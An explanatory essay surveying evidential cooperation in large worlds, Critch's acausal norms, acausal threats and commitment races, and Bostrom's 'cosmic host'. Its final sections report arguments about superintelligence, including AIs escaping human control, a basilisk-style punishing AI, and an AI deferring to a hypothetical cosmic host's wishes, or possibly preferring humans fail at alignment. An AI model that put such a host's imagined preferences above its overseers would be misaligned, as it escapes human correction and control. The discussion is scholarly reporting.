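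He explains this with a donation game in which each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. If one player's decision to give makes each of the other 19 more likely to give by *d*, that player expects an extra 19 × 2 × *d* dollars. This is more than $5 if *d* is above about 13 percentage points. With 2,000 other players, *d* would only have to be above an eighth of a percentage point.

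The same calculation applies to distant civilisations. Suppose that helping others costs an agent 1 unit, that each distant helper produces 0.1 units of what the agent wants, and that the agent's decision to help raises each one's chance of helping by 0.001. With *N* such agents, helping is worthwhile if

*N* × 0.001 × 0.1 > 1,

so *N* must be above 10,000. That is a tiny number if the universe is as large as Oesterheld thinks it probably is. He uses "multiverse" for any such universe, whether it has many separate parts with different physical laws or is merely infinite in space. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents don't correlate with us at all, he argues, the rest could be numerous enough. If a billion agents each become 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

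Multiplying a small probability by a huge number looks suspicious. Oesterheld replies that a small chance repeated across many nearly independent agents makes it very likely that some of them will help, so the agent isn't relying on one unlikely outcome. This holds if each agent separately has a small chance of following, but not if there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the theory of correlated decisions is right and everyone follows, and a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody does. The expected value is the same in that case, but the agent almost certainly gives up its 1 unit and gets nothing in return. An infinite universe raises a further problem, because the totals on both sides may be infinite and hard to compare.

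### Why ignorance helps

Distance weakens the arguments from reputation, but it helps superrational cooperation by keeping agents from learning what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who sees a player's reply in the donation game and, based on years of accurate predictions, tells the player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence of what the others will do, so an ordinary evidential decision theorist switches to defecting. If the postal worker gives every player this kind of information, they all defect and do worse than they would have without it. They would have defected even if they had been told that the others would cooperate.

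An agent cannot observe civilisations beyond the reach of any signal, so its own reasoning may be some of the best evidence it has about them. Later writers renamed Oesterheld's proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, because it treats one's own decision as evidence. Causal decision theorists deny that such evidence is a reason to act, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

### Wanting something elsewhere

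For us to help a distant agent whose decisions correlate with ours, the agent must also care about what happens here. Oesterheld gives the example of the Namuhs, a species with art, humour and advanced decision theory who care only about Namuhs and can't exist under our physical laws. We can do nothing for them, however closely their thinking matches ours. He also describes brilliant mathematicians who want interesting theorems to be known somewhere, by anyone. They are hard to help because they will probably find any theorem we could prove.

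The agents must also have something to gain from the exchange. Suppose a queen in one universe wants only paperclips, a king in another wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton she can't turn into paperclips, so they gain nothing by helping each other. If practice makes each of them more efficient at producing one item, they do worse by making both than by specialising.

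Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because resources usually serve some goals better than others. He imagines someone who wants to reduce suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. They can reduce it by 1 more unit, or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents who value art, science and happiness. Somewhere else, an agent who values art may live in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering, which she could relieve with few resources. Both do better if each takes the opportunity the other would value, though neither will ever learn that the other exists.

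### Help that nobody returns

The earlier arguments were about cooperating with someone who could reward the agent, but Oesterheld argues that a superrational agent should also help those who can never help it. In one example, six players sit in a circle, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the player who helped them. If the game were repeated, a player's cooperation might eventually lead the player before them to cooperate, but one unreliable player would be enough to prevent this. A superrational player has reason to give as long as they believe that the player before them thinks as they do. If all six reason this way, everyone gives, and everyone gets $5 instead of $2.

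He then changes the circle to a long line. The first player has nobody behind them, so they can't receive anything. If players don't know their positions, each should give, since each probably has somebody behind them. If they do know, the first player keeps the $2, the second expects this and does the same, and cooperation collapses along the line, much as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

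Oesterheld proposes that players be updateless, which means following the policy they would have chosen before they learned their position. The first player would then give $5 away and get nothing. A player who already knows they are first may not find this persuasive. When a player adopts the policy also affects whether they can expect others to reason the same way. If a player commits to it only after learning that they are near the back of the line, that player's commitment is not good evidence about what players at the front will do.

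A superrational agent can leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every participant can see that this exclusion doesn't affect them, so it gives nobody a reason to exclude anyone else. Narrower exclusions are risky, as Oesterheld illustrates with a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. Dennis wants this exception so he can gain at the others' expense, and the players who think like him will each find an exception for themselves.

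For the same reason, the mimic who defeated cooperators in the previous section gains nothing here, where agents cannot see each other. If an agent decides to talk about cooperation but do as little as possible, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. Oesterheld therefore thinks that only a sincere attempt to help is useful.

### One sum for everyone

An agent that accepts this argument still has to decide how much to help. Oesterheld considers *n* perfectly correlated agents, each of whom can produce either *u* units for its own goals or *v* units for each of *k* others chosen at random. If everyone helps, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being picked by any given helper, so it expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *v* = *kv* units. Helping is therefore better whenever *kv* is greater than *u*. With one recipient, an agent should help a stranger whenever the stranger would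 gain even slightly more than the agent gives up.

This condition does not include the number of agents, *n*, although the earlier example needed a large *N* because each helper produced 0.1 units for the agent however many other agents wanted help. If helpers have to divide their efforts, the extra helpers in a larger universe are offset by the extra agents who want help. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) about multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR, Oesterheld's name for his proposal), Lukas Gloor concludes that the benefits come from differences in what agents want and are good at, not from the number of participants, so a large universe does not by itself make the stakes overwhelming.

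Oesterheld concludes that all participants should act on the same compromise utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it, and the compromise function is a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions. The weighted sum follows from an assumption that is hard to reject, which is that if every participant likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise function should rank it at least as high. According to a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, only weighted sums satisfy this assumption.

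An example from Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, illustrates why everyone should use the same weights. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and they live in different universes. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on them in one universe are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

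Bob's fifth unit adds only about 0.33 to his total, but the first unit Alice spends on his goals would add 1.41. If they each give the other one unit, Alice still has 10 and Bob gains about 1.1. More generally, Alice and Bob can make some exchange of this kind that benefits both unless they weigh their goals against each other in the same way. Treutlein proves this for any number of participants, as long as the trade-offs between their goals are smooth and what happens in one universe doesn't affect the value of what happens in another. The second condition excludes, for example, anyone who cares about average happiness across all universes.

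### Choosing the weights

Many sets of weights would leave both Alice and Bob better off, but they would prefer different ones. One option is to scale every utility function from 0 to 1 and add them up. Oesterheld objects that this could make a millionaire spend half her fortune on a beggar's goals in return for very little, so she would have no reason to take part. He would prefer everyone to expect the same gain from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources they contribute. He also sees promise in a method that adjusts for how widely each agent's utilities vary.

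Treutlein shows that the last method can fail too. In his example, one player can give the other 3 units by giving up 1, and the other can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities vary equally, so the method adds them unchanged, and the total is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice. That player ends up worse off than without a compromise. Oesterheld might answer that a third agent could repay the first player, but that requires more than two participants.

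Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the participants' gains over what they would get without a deal. Under this solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets about 11.3 instead of 10, and Bob about 3.85 instead of 3.16. Although nobody actually bargains, Treutlein argues that the solution could be a focal point for reasoners elsewhere, because it follows from a few simple axioms and economists have already found it.

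The solution requires a baseline, but agents who have never been in contact have no obvious "no deal" outcome to measure gains from. It can also be unstable, because some participants might do better by leaving and cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### When agents don't know who is out there

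Alice and Bob each know what the other wants. In Treutlein's fuller model, an agent knows only its own type (its values and circumstances) and has beliefs about how common the other types are. When there are very many agents, what an agent does in its own universe hardly affects the total value it gets. It should therefore weigh what it gains when agents of other types help it against what it loses when other agents of its own type help strangers instead of pursuing the values they share with it.

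The second effect raises the number of potential helpers needed in the earlier example. Suppose that 1,000 distant agents share the agent's values, and that its decision to help also raises the probability that each of them gives up 1 unit of what it wants by 0.001. The expected loss is then 2 units instead of 1, and the agent needs 20,000 potential helpers with other values instead of 10,000. If the correlation with the like-minded agents is ten times stronger, which seems plausible, the loss is 11 units and the agent needs 110,000 potential helpers. A larger universe doesn't remove this problem, because it contains more agents of both kinds. In a very large universe, whether helping is worthwhile depends on the ratio between the agent's influence on those who share its values and its influence on those who don't.

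Beliefs about who exists also affect the size of the gains. One of Treutlein's toy models has two types of agent with equal resources. Value in each universe grows with the square root of the resources spent, so four times the resources produce twice the value. Each type may think its own values are more common, because it can treat its own existence as evidence. The gains from the best symmetrical deal depend on this belief.

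| Believed share of agents with the other values | Share of resources each agent gives to the other values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains shrink much faster than the belief, because each agent expects fewer helpers and expects each of them to give less. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when value grows with the logarithm of resources. An agent that values each additional unit of the same thing equally would gain nothing in this symmetrical model.

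Treutlein also adapts an equilibrium concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to describe superrational agents. In a dependency equilibrium, players have beliefs about how all their actions are correlated, and each player's action has the highest expected value given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, but Treutlein proves that the same is true of any outcome that everyone prefers to the one in which they ignore each other. The concept therefore shows that superrational cooperation is consistent, but not which deal the agents would expect one another to follow.

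### Learning what strangers value

Oesterheld suggests two ways to estimate what distant participants want. One is to study human values, especially those of people who take superrationality seriously. The other is to study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, to see which human values are likely to recur elsewhere. Both methods are limited because humans are the only example available, very few of them reason superrationally, and most participants elsewhere might be artificial minds or otherwise unlike us.

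The guesses needn't be exact, however, if the values of evolved beings are spread fairly evenly, because a slightly wrong guess then helps somebody else, who may well be a participant too. A slightly wrong guess would help nobody if values formed a few tight clusters with empty space between them. Oesterheld finds the even spread more plausible, because in a large enough universe every possible combination of ideas will have arisen.

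The only human values relevant here are wishes about what happens far away, since distant agents can't act on any others, and these often differ from what people want for those close to them. Oesterheld reports research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legalising cannabis or limiting climate change. Participants' support for a change depended reliably only on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less consistently. If other species are similar, distant agents may care a good deal about whether people here treat each other well. Oesterheld treats this as tentative, since opinions about the future of one's own society may not carry over to aliens.

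An agent that interprets strangers' values to suit itself, for example by assuming they would agree with it if they thought harder, should expect distant agents to interpret its values in the same way. Oesterheld admits that he might like to believe that environmentalists would support intervening in nature once they had thought about the suffering of wild animals. He would not want environmentalists to decide that he would agree with them after spending enough time in beautiful landscapes.

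### Rules of thumb

No human could calculate the compromise utility function, so Gloor's essay proposes cooperation heuristics, simple rules that roughly approximate it. The most basic is to help other participants' values when a small sacrifice would benefit them a lot, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. CLR labels the whole essay highly speculative.

The difficulty is that participants differ in how common their values are, how easy they are to help, how much others know about them and what they are good at. Gloor illustrates this with two invented groups. Straightforwardists want things that most participants also want, while Complicatedists want unusual things that are hard to provide. Straightforwardists might adopt the rule "do whatever helps the most value systems" and hope that everyone will too. But the rule appeals to them because it favours them, and Complicatedists have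 no such reason to adopt it. Gloor calls it superrationalizing when the rule people think they follow differs from the one that guides them.

Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake of working on popular causes and trusting that somebody better placed will look after their own unusual ones. If even they don't look for opportunities to help rare values, they have little reason to think others do.

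Gloor advises people to consider only the values they can observe on Earth, while allowing for historical accidents that made some of them unusually common here. They should ask the supporters of each what would help, drop projects that mainly harm one another, and concentrate on what they do better than other participants. They might also spend an hour a month thinking about how to help a value system chosen at random. The people they help on Earth needn't be the ones whose decisions correlate with theirs, because if everyone helps the strangers they understand best, somebody far away who understands our values should be helping us.

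This makes the proposal easier to use, but harder to tell whether it works. Someone who keeps making bad deals in ordinary trade eventually notices, but an agent that gives too much to the wrong causes gets no feedback, because it never sees what distant agents do.

### How this compares with ordinary decency

Oesterheld concludes that people who accept the argument should promote ordinary cooperation on Earth, moral pluralism and moral reflection. They should also try to ensure that their descendants, who will be better at working out what distant agents want, cooperate superrationally. Campaigning for one's own values against someone else's becomes less attractive, because it is evidence that people with opposing values are campaigning too. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities on opposite sides of an issue such as gun control should take some of the money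 they spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause they both support.

Much of this is what a considerate person would do anyway. Gloor says his basic rule is good even for people who reject superrationality, since they have plenty of normal reasons to cooperate. The argument adds most where those reasons are weakest, for example when nobody will know about a good deed or when the people whose values it serves can't return the favour. It can also require far more than decency does, because with impartial weights, an agent's own goals count for no more than any other participant's, apart from differences in power and in how common each set of values is.

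In other respects it requires less. The argument gives participants no reason to help those who can't reason superrationally, such as infants and animals, except to the extent that some participant cares about them. The participants' goals may also be terrible. Oesterheld describes a donation game between twenty sadists whose prizes are hours in which to torture a slave. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, even though this results in more torture than if they had all defected, as ordinary decency would require.

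This argument therefore supports norms against theft and deceit less directly than Critch's does. Nobody can rob or lie to a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal, so an agent that cheats a neighbour defects against distant participants only if enough of them mind cheating wherever it happens, or mind its effects. There is some reason to expect that they do, since many people who avoid lying also dislike it when strangers lie to each other, and Bain's participants cared about how moral a future society would be. If distant participants are mostly like that, a superrational agent should weigh their dislike of a secret lie against what it would gain by lying. The argument gives it no reason to tell the truth if they care only about art or theorems.

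## Acausal norms and the cosmic host

An agent can take part in ECL without predicting what any particular stranger will do, because its own choice is evidence of what agents who reason like it will choose. In acausal trade, each side does what the other wants, without communicating, because it predicts that the other will do the same. This is more demanding, because each side must predict how a particular partner's behaviour depends on its own, even though the partner may think quite differently.

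### Paperclips for happy animals

Critch's essay *acausal normalcy* gives an example in which civilisation A wants animals to live happy lives and civilisation B wants beautiful paperclips. They can't exchange signals, but A might make some paperclips for B while B gives some animals happy lives for A.

Suppose A and B can each give up 1 unit of what they want to provide 3 units of what the other wants. If both help, each ends up 2 units ahead. B helps only if it predicts that A will help, and its prediction is right with probability *r*. If A helps, it expects to gain 3*r* − 1 units. If A doesn't help, it expects to gain 3(1 − *r*), because B will sometimes help by mistake. Helping is therefore better for A when *r* is above two-thirds. This assumes A is certain that B exists. If A is unsure, then even if B predicts perfectly, A should help only if it thinks B is more than one-third likely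 to exist.

B can be a partner even if its mind is nothing like A's, as long as it can predict A and makes its help depend on the prediction. If B would help regardless, A has no reason to make paperclips, even if A can easily predict B. In ECL, by contrast, a near-copy of A would be a good partner even if neither could model the other. A causal decision theorist sees no reason to take part in either arrangement.

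### Why norms may matter more than deals

Critch accepts that such trades could make sense but thinks they get too much attention. In the usual story, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. He argues that civilisations would do better to write arguments or proofs about each other, which take much less computation and needn't go on forever. Payor's lemma, for instance, establishes a group's cooperation in six lines.

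A commenter under the essay doubted that simulation would disappear. A civilisation could replace the inner simulations with rough guesses, and if every method has diminishing returns, a mixture of methods is probably best. Simulations can also influence causal decision theorists. If they suspect they are being simulated, they have a causal reason to behave well, because the simulator may respond to what they do.

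Critch also thinks it is inefficient to trade with one partner at a time. Suppose A puts the chance of any response at 20 per cent. If A sacrifices 1 unit to make paperclips for B, it can expect 0.6 units in return. If the same sacrifice provided something that 1,000 civilisations wanted, and each would do 0.01 units of good for A in return, A would expect 2 units. The larger number of partners would bring no advantage if each wanted a different ornament, because A would have to divide its efforts. A rule of conduct avoids this problem, because a single act of restraint satisfies everyone who wants restraint.

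Finally, Critch argues that civilisations can influence what the whole group values or tolerates. A trade may harm third parties, and a rule against harmful trades is as easy to write down as a trade. Civilisations could support the rule with embargoes on certain kinds of trade. If A gains 2 units from a deal, but 1,000 others object and each withdraws 0.01 units of help, A loses 10 units of help and should drop the deal.

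An acausal norm is a rule that isolated agents support because each can work out that the others would support it. Critch thinks that moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, is the closest humans have come to working out such rules. A philosopher might ask what beings like philosophers should do when they are all asking the same question. Critch cites Payor's lemma to show that this kind of reasoning can reach an end, even though it seems circular.

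However, the lemma doesn't help much with choosing the rule. It applies equally well to "respect your neighbours" and "paint every asteroid blue", provided that everyone is disposed to adopt the rule once they find the right proof. Isolated civilisations can't inspect one another for that disposition. Something else therefore has to make one rule stand out. Critch suggests a feedback loop in which common behaviour becomes a focal point for what everyone agrees is desirable, and that agreement makes the behaviour more common.

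### Boundaries

Critch's best candidate for a starting point is respect for boundaries. *Acausal normalcy* defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" seems more important than "copy each season's fashions" because it has more to do with respecting boundaries.

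He gives two reasons to expect other civilisations to agree. Moral beings can't exist or function without boundaries, so nearly all of them have something to gain from the norm. Boundaries such as membranes and fences also exist regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so someone who considers a rule about them can easily imagine many others considering the same rule. He leaves the full argument for another occasion.

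Critch suggests that aliens should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth, and that civilisations connected to us only acausally should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves or with their ideas and artefacts. He doesn't explain how a civilisation with no causal contact with us could ask. It would presumably have to predict whether we would agree, and if it wants to spread, it has a motive to predict that we would.

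Wei Dai asked why the result should be a set of norms. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's, much as Oesterheld proposes for ECL. Critch answered that merging is a vulnerable step, because a partner may have rewritten itself to have exaggerated preferences.

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and each values a unit at 1. B changes itself so that it values each unit at 100. Maximising the sum of their utilities would now give B everything, but maximising the product of their gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, would still give each of them 5, because multiplying B's utilities by 100 doesn't change which division has the largest product. Critch cites Scott Garrabrant's remark that adding utilities is more like having no boundary and multiplying them is more like having one. Gains also have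 to be measured from what each side would have without a deal, so the parties need to know who controls what before they begin. Critch concludes that handling boundaries is more basic than handling utilities.

This is a good reason to think that a merger would need rules about boundaries, but a weaker reason to think that those rules would resemble human ones. Wei Dai also pointed out that most members of the acausal economy might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Another commenter expected aggressive expansion and exploitation of resources, since the civilisations that expand most end up controlling the most. Such agents might guard their own boundaries fiercely but disagree with humans about which other agents have boundaries.

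### What the norms wouldn't do

Critch warns that *acausal normalcy* isn't a solution to AI safety. Humans often treat each other badly, so clearly not everyone who could work out the norms follows them. He strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them either. A commenter added that norms among established civilisations might have little influence on a new civilisation during the years when it builds its first superintelligence. Critch agreed, and said that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

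He offers some reassurance to those who fear that acausal reasoning would tell a species to give up its own survival. Most species that exist do so because they want to, so most would oppose a rule against existing. This argument rules out a norm that everybody should disappear, but not one that favours older civilisations over newcomers, since the older ones could support that without endangering themselves.

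### Doubts about normality

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, reviewed *acausal normalcy* on LessWrong. She agreed that civilisations would mostly use abstract reasoning instead of literal simulation, and that thinking about the acausal economy as a whole is probably useful. But she doubted that human moral philosophy is a good guide to it, since that philosophy probably contains biases specific to humans and to life on Earth. The norms may also depend on facts about the wider cosmos that nobody here knows. For all we know, she wrote, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that we are unaware of.

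Kosoy found it plausible but far from clear that boundaries play a key role, since Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models. She was also unconvinced by the use of proofs, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows a natural way to extend the results far beyond toy programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. She does expect there to be some mathematical justification for superrationality, but along other lines.

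Kosoy also asked who counts as one of the "others" whose boundaries a civilisation should respect. Humans might not be advanced enough, or they might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals, in which case others could defect against them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *acausal normalcy*, who had reached similar conclusions through ECL, guessed that the partners would be everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and keep them. Exploiters would then exclude themselves. The idea is attractive, but an isolated agent can't check anyone's honesty, and humans who sincerely believe in boundaries still disagree about whether to extend them to animals such as pigs.

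Another reader doubted that any of this would turn out to be normal. If civilisations that took acausal reasoning seriously devoted most of their resources to it, the result might look very strange from outside, even if every rule they followed sounded familiar. In reply, someone compared the acausal economy to human society, whose behaviour people can roughly predict with concepts such as government and culture without simulating each person. The comparison assumes that the acausal economy also has broad patterns that such concepts can capture. If it doesn't, an agent may need to simulate each partner accurately, and the reasoning Critch relies on, which takes little computation, would fail.

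### Threats

The forecasts that make acausal trade possible also make threats possible. Instead of offering happy animals, B could adopt a policy of creating miserable ones unless A makes paperclips. Suppose B gains 3 units if A gives in and spends 1 unit of resources if it carries out the threat. If A gives in with probability *y*, the policy is worth 3*y* − (1 − *y*) to B, which is positive if *y* is above 25 per cent. B therefore has no reason to threaten an agent that it predicts will rarely give in.

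To refuse, A needs the kind of disposition that Gauthier wanted for keeping promises. Once A believes the threat is real, giving up 1 unit may look much better than letting the animals suffer. But A faces the threat only because B predicted that A would think this way. A functional or updateless agent can refuse for that reason. If B predicted A wrongly, though, or ignores what A is like, refusing doesn't protect the animals.

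B also has a reason to bluff. It wants A to expect punishment, but once A has refused, punishing A uses up resources without changing A's choice, and A will never see whether B did it. B can still gain from carrying out the threat if this makes other victims more likely to give in. Suppose it makes each of 10,000 similar victims 0.1 percentage points more likely to give in, and B gains 3 units from each one who does. B then expects to gain 30 units for the 1 it spends. If the victims firmly refuse, the punishment makes none of them more likely to give in, and B loses the unit it spent.

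Critch had heard that thinking about acausal trade had harmed some people's mental health, especially through stories about a "basilisk", usually an imagined future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. He blames framings of the subject that focused too much on the worst possible trades. A human can't model a distant superintelligence well enough to know that it has made a particular threat, or that the threat depends on what that human does. This objection to such threats is much weaker for advanced civilisations, which might be able to model one another in detail.

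Norms could help there. A commenter under the essay mentioned *Project Lawful*, a work of fiction. A late section of it argues that agents would probably coordinate acausally to avoid "pessimizing" one another's utility functions, which means deliberately bringing about what another agent most wants to avoid. Nearly every civilisation could be a victim, so nearly all have a reason to support such a rule. Applying it would require a way to tell threats from offers. An embargo withholds a benefit, while a threat creates a harm, but this distinction depends on what each side would have done if it had ignored the other. Agents who have never been in contact may disagree about that baseline, as with the Nash bargaining solution.

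### Races to commit

Two civilisations that want to trade can still fight over the terms. Suppose A and B can create 10 units of value between them, and each can either be moderate or commit to demanding 8. If both are moderate, they get 5 each. If only one demands 8, it gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If both demand 8, they make no deal and get nothing.

If the other side makes the high demand with probability *p*, making the high demand is worth 8(1 − *p*) and being moderate is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. The high demand is better when *p* is below 60 per cent. If both sides make the high demand 60 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing its approach, but each expects only 3.2 units instead of the 5 it would get if both were moderate, and they fail to agree 36 per cent of the time.

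An agent can do better by committing first if the other side predicts the commitment and adapts to it. Between isolated agents, committing first can mean committing early in one's own reasoning rather than earlier in time. An agent commits before it has worked out what its partner has done, so that the partner has to adapt. This can lead to a commitment race, in which both sides have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully and may lock themselves into incompatible demands.

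One answer is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If A accepts 2 units 60 per cent of the time, B expects 4.8 from demanding 8, less than the 5 from an even split, so B has no reason to try it. This policy also reduces the losses when two agents disagree about what is fair. If B sincerely thinks it deserves 6, A can accept about 83 per cent of the time without making B's demand more profitable than an even split, so most deals still go ahead. The closer their ideas of fairness are, the less they lose, so a widely shared norm about fair division would be valuable even if it were somewhat arbitrary.

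### Bostrom's cosmic host

Critch's acausal society has no ruler, though some members may have more influence than others. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) starts from the powerful members. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligences, beings who run simulations, or gods.

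Bostrom thinks there probably is a host, because it could exist in several ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If space is flat or open, roughly the same everywhere and simply connected (loosely, it doesn't loop back on itself), it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Theories of cosmic inflation and string theory may allow for a vast number of other universes. Some religions describe beings who would qualify. Humans may also create a member of the host by building superintelligence. Bostrom is much less confident that there are aliens within the observable universe, and says they are arguably not even likely.

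The chance that we are simulated may also depend on how we interpret quantum physics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that determines whether somebody will run a vast number of simulations. Suppose the number is 1,000 and one original world like ours exists either way. If only one result happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 per cent. If both happen, with a weight of one half each, the simulated worlds have a total weight of 500 and the original has a weight of 1, so the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. The expected number of simulated worlds, weighted by branch, is 500 in both cases. The interpretation may therefore change what we should believe about our own situation without changing what would be best for the world as a whole.

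These routes to a host have very different consequences for an agent with its own goals. A simulator may be able to reward the agent, but a civilisation in another universe can't causally affect it. We can be much more confident that a host exists somewhere than that it can causally affect us.

### Influence without control

According to Bostrom, a host might care about places it doesn't control for the sake of the beings who live there or for strategic reasons. For example, a strategic reason could arise if host members X and Y both model a human. X may want the human to behave in a certain way because how Y treats X depends on what Y's model of the human shows.

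A simulator could control our world but choose not to, for example because interfering would ruin its research. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm.

The host can use something like acausal trade to influence a region it can't reach. If people in that region care about what happens elsewhere, the host can do more of what they want in its own region when it models them as behaving the way it wishes. They can take this into account when they decide how to act. The host could also gain direct influence later if aliens arrive, a simulator starts intervening, or a civilisation builds a superintelligence that joins the host.

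### Prudence and morality

Cosmic norms, if there are any, would be something like the rules of a club or the Geneva Conventions on the largest scale. Bostrom thinks we would have moral reasons to respect them, and also prudential ones, because our interests may depend on whether we do. An agent can test the prudential reason as it would test Critch's case for keeping norms, by comparing how it expects others to respond with what it gives up.

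Bostrom sees three possible moral reasons to follow cosmic norms. First, these norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what morality is. Second, they might deserve respect as house rules do. A guest follows a host's odd requests, and a strong passenger doesn't shut the window of a sleeping compartment when everyone else wants it open. Third, if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, the cosmic host might know more about them than we do. It would be surprising if humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, were better judges of them than the average member of the cosmic host.

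For an agent that cares only about its own goals, only the prudential reason matters. Bostrom notes that this reason may be temporary. Some prudential reasons depend on not knowing one's position. In Oesterheld's line of players, for example, each player should give if they don't know who is first. A civilisation that later learns it is in an unusually safe position might lose its reason to cooperate. If the host expects this, it may care whether the civilisation, while still uncertain, chooses to become something that will keep the norms even without that reason.

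### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence humans build should be a good cosmic citizen, and compares this to raising a child to respect the norms of its community. Such an AI would cooperate broadly and contribute to the wider order without asserting itself too much. It could still use some of its resources for its makers' goals or its own. He thinks this would be wiser and less selfish than caring only about humans and other life on Earth.

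Bostrom also thinks the cosmic host may want us to build superintelligence. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out cosmic norms and acting on them, so the host would have more influence here. If it were fully aligned with the host, it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this, which limits how bad its creation could be from the host's point of view. The host may therefore dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Bostrom contrasts a leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety mechanisms with a worldwide six-month ban. The pause tends to end because competitors will catch up, but support for the ban and the power to enforce it may keep growing.

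It is less clear whether the host would want the AI to share human values. Bostrom thinks that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. An AI with goals like these can be satisfied with a modest share, which makes it easier for the host to accommodate. If AIs that escape human control usually want unlimited resources for competing purposes, the host should prefer that humans solve alignment. But if such AIs nearly always want the same thing, and they make up most of the host, the host may prefer that humans fail to solve it.

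This argument relies heavily on guesses about beings nobody has observed. Someone who already wants to build superintelligence quickly could easily imagine a host that agrees, just as participants in ECL can interpret strangers' values to suit themselves. Bostrom presents the paper as a draft and says it doesn't cover every consideration relevant to an overall judgement. He also warns that the host may examine how we reached a decision as well as what we decided, and that game theory itself "may be morally suspect".

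### What has to be true

The argument needs more than the existence of a host. At least five assumptions have to hold:

1. Powerful civilisations are rational enough for ideas such as preferences, strategy and agreement to apply to them.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens on a very large scale, including in places like Earth.
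4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence, or its makers, can find out what those preferences are.

If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. An agent might still act on those odds if the stakes were high enough. The last assumption is especially important because norms can't guide action until somebody has some idea of what they are. Pure reasoning may not be enough to establish that a host exists, let alone what it wants.

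Coordination could produce norms by three main routes, each with its own weak point.

| Route | How norms would form | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Neighbours negotiate, trade and respond to breaches | One side is so strong that it simply dictates, or nobody can make credible promises over long delays |
| Influence beyond one's territory | Strong civilisations shape what others do without governing them | Conquest takes fewer resources than influence, or they don't care what others do |
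| Modelling and correlation | Isolated civilisations choose policies in the expectation that others choose matching ones | They reason too differently, or don't accept non-causal reasons |

Contact between civilisations might produce norms much like those on Earth, but perhaps only for conduct that neighbours can check at a shared border, since conduct deep inside a civilisation's territory would be harder to verify. If one side can impose its will with almost no effort or risk, its demands are better described as domination than as norms. The weaker side would then have more prudential reason to obey, but less moral reason.

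Many capable civilisations might also remain outside the host. If the host's members held only a small share of the total power, they would have less claim to make agreements on behalf of the cosmos, and a newcomer might do better by cooperating with the outsiders.

### Deference, tolerance and being watched

Bostrom and Critch both think that a new civilisation should take the views of others seriously, and both allow it some influence over the norms, but they differ on how much it should defer. Bostrom lists ways of allocating votes, such as one per person, one per civilisation or one per joule of available energy, and says that we shouldn't insist on the scheme we find fairest. In his view, the existing order would determine how hard we may push for our own goals. He recommends humility, deference and goodwill towards the host because our present position is so inferior.

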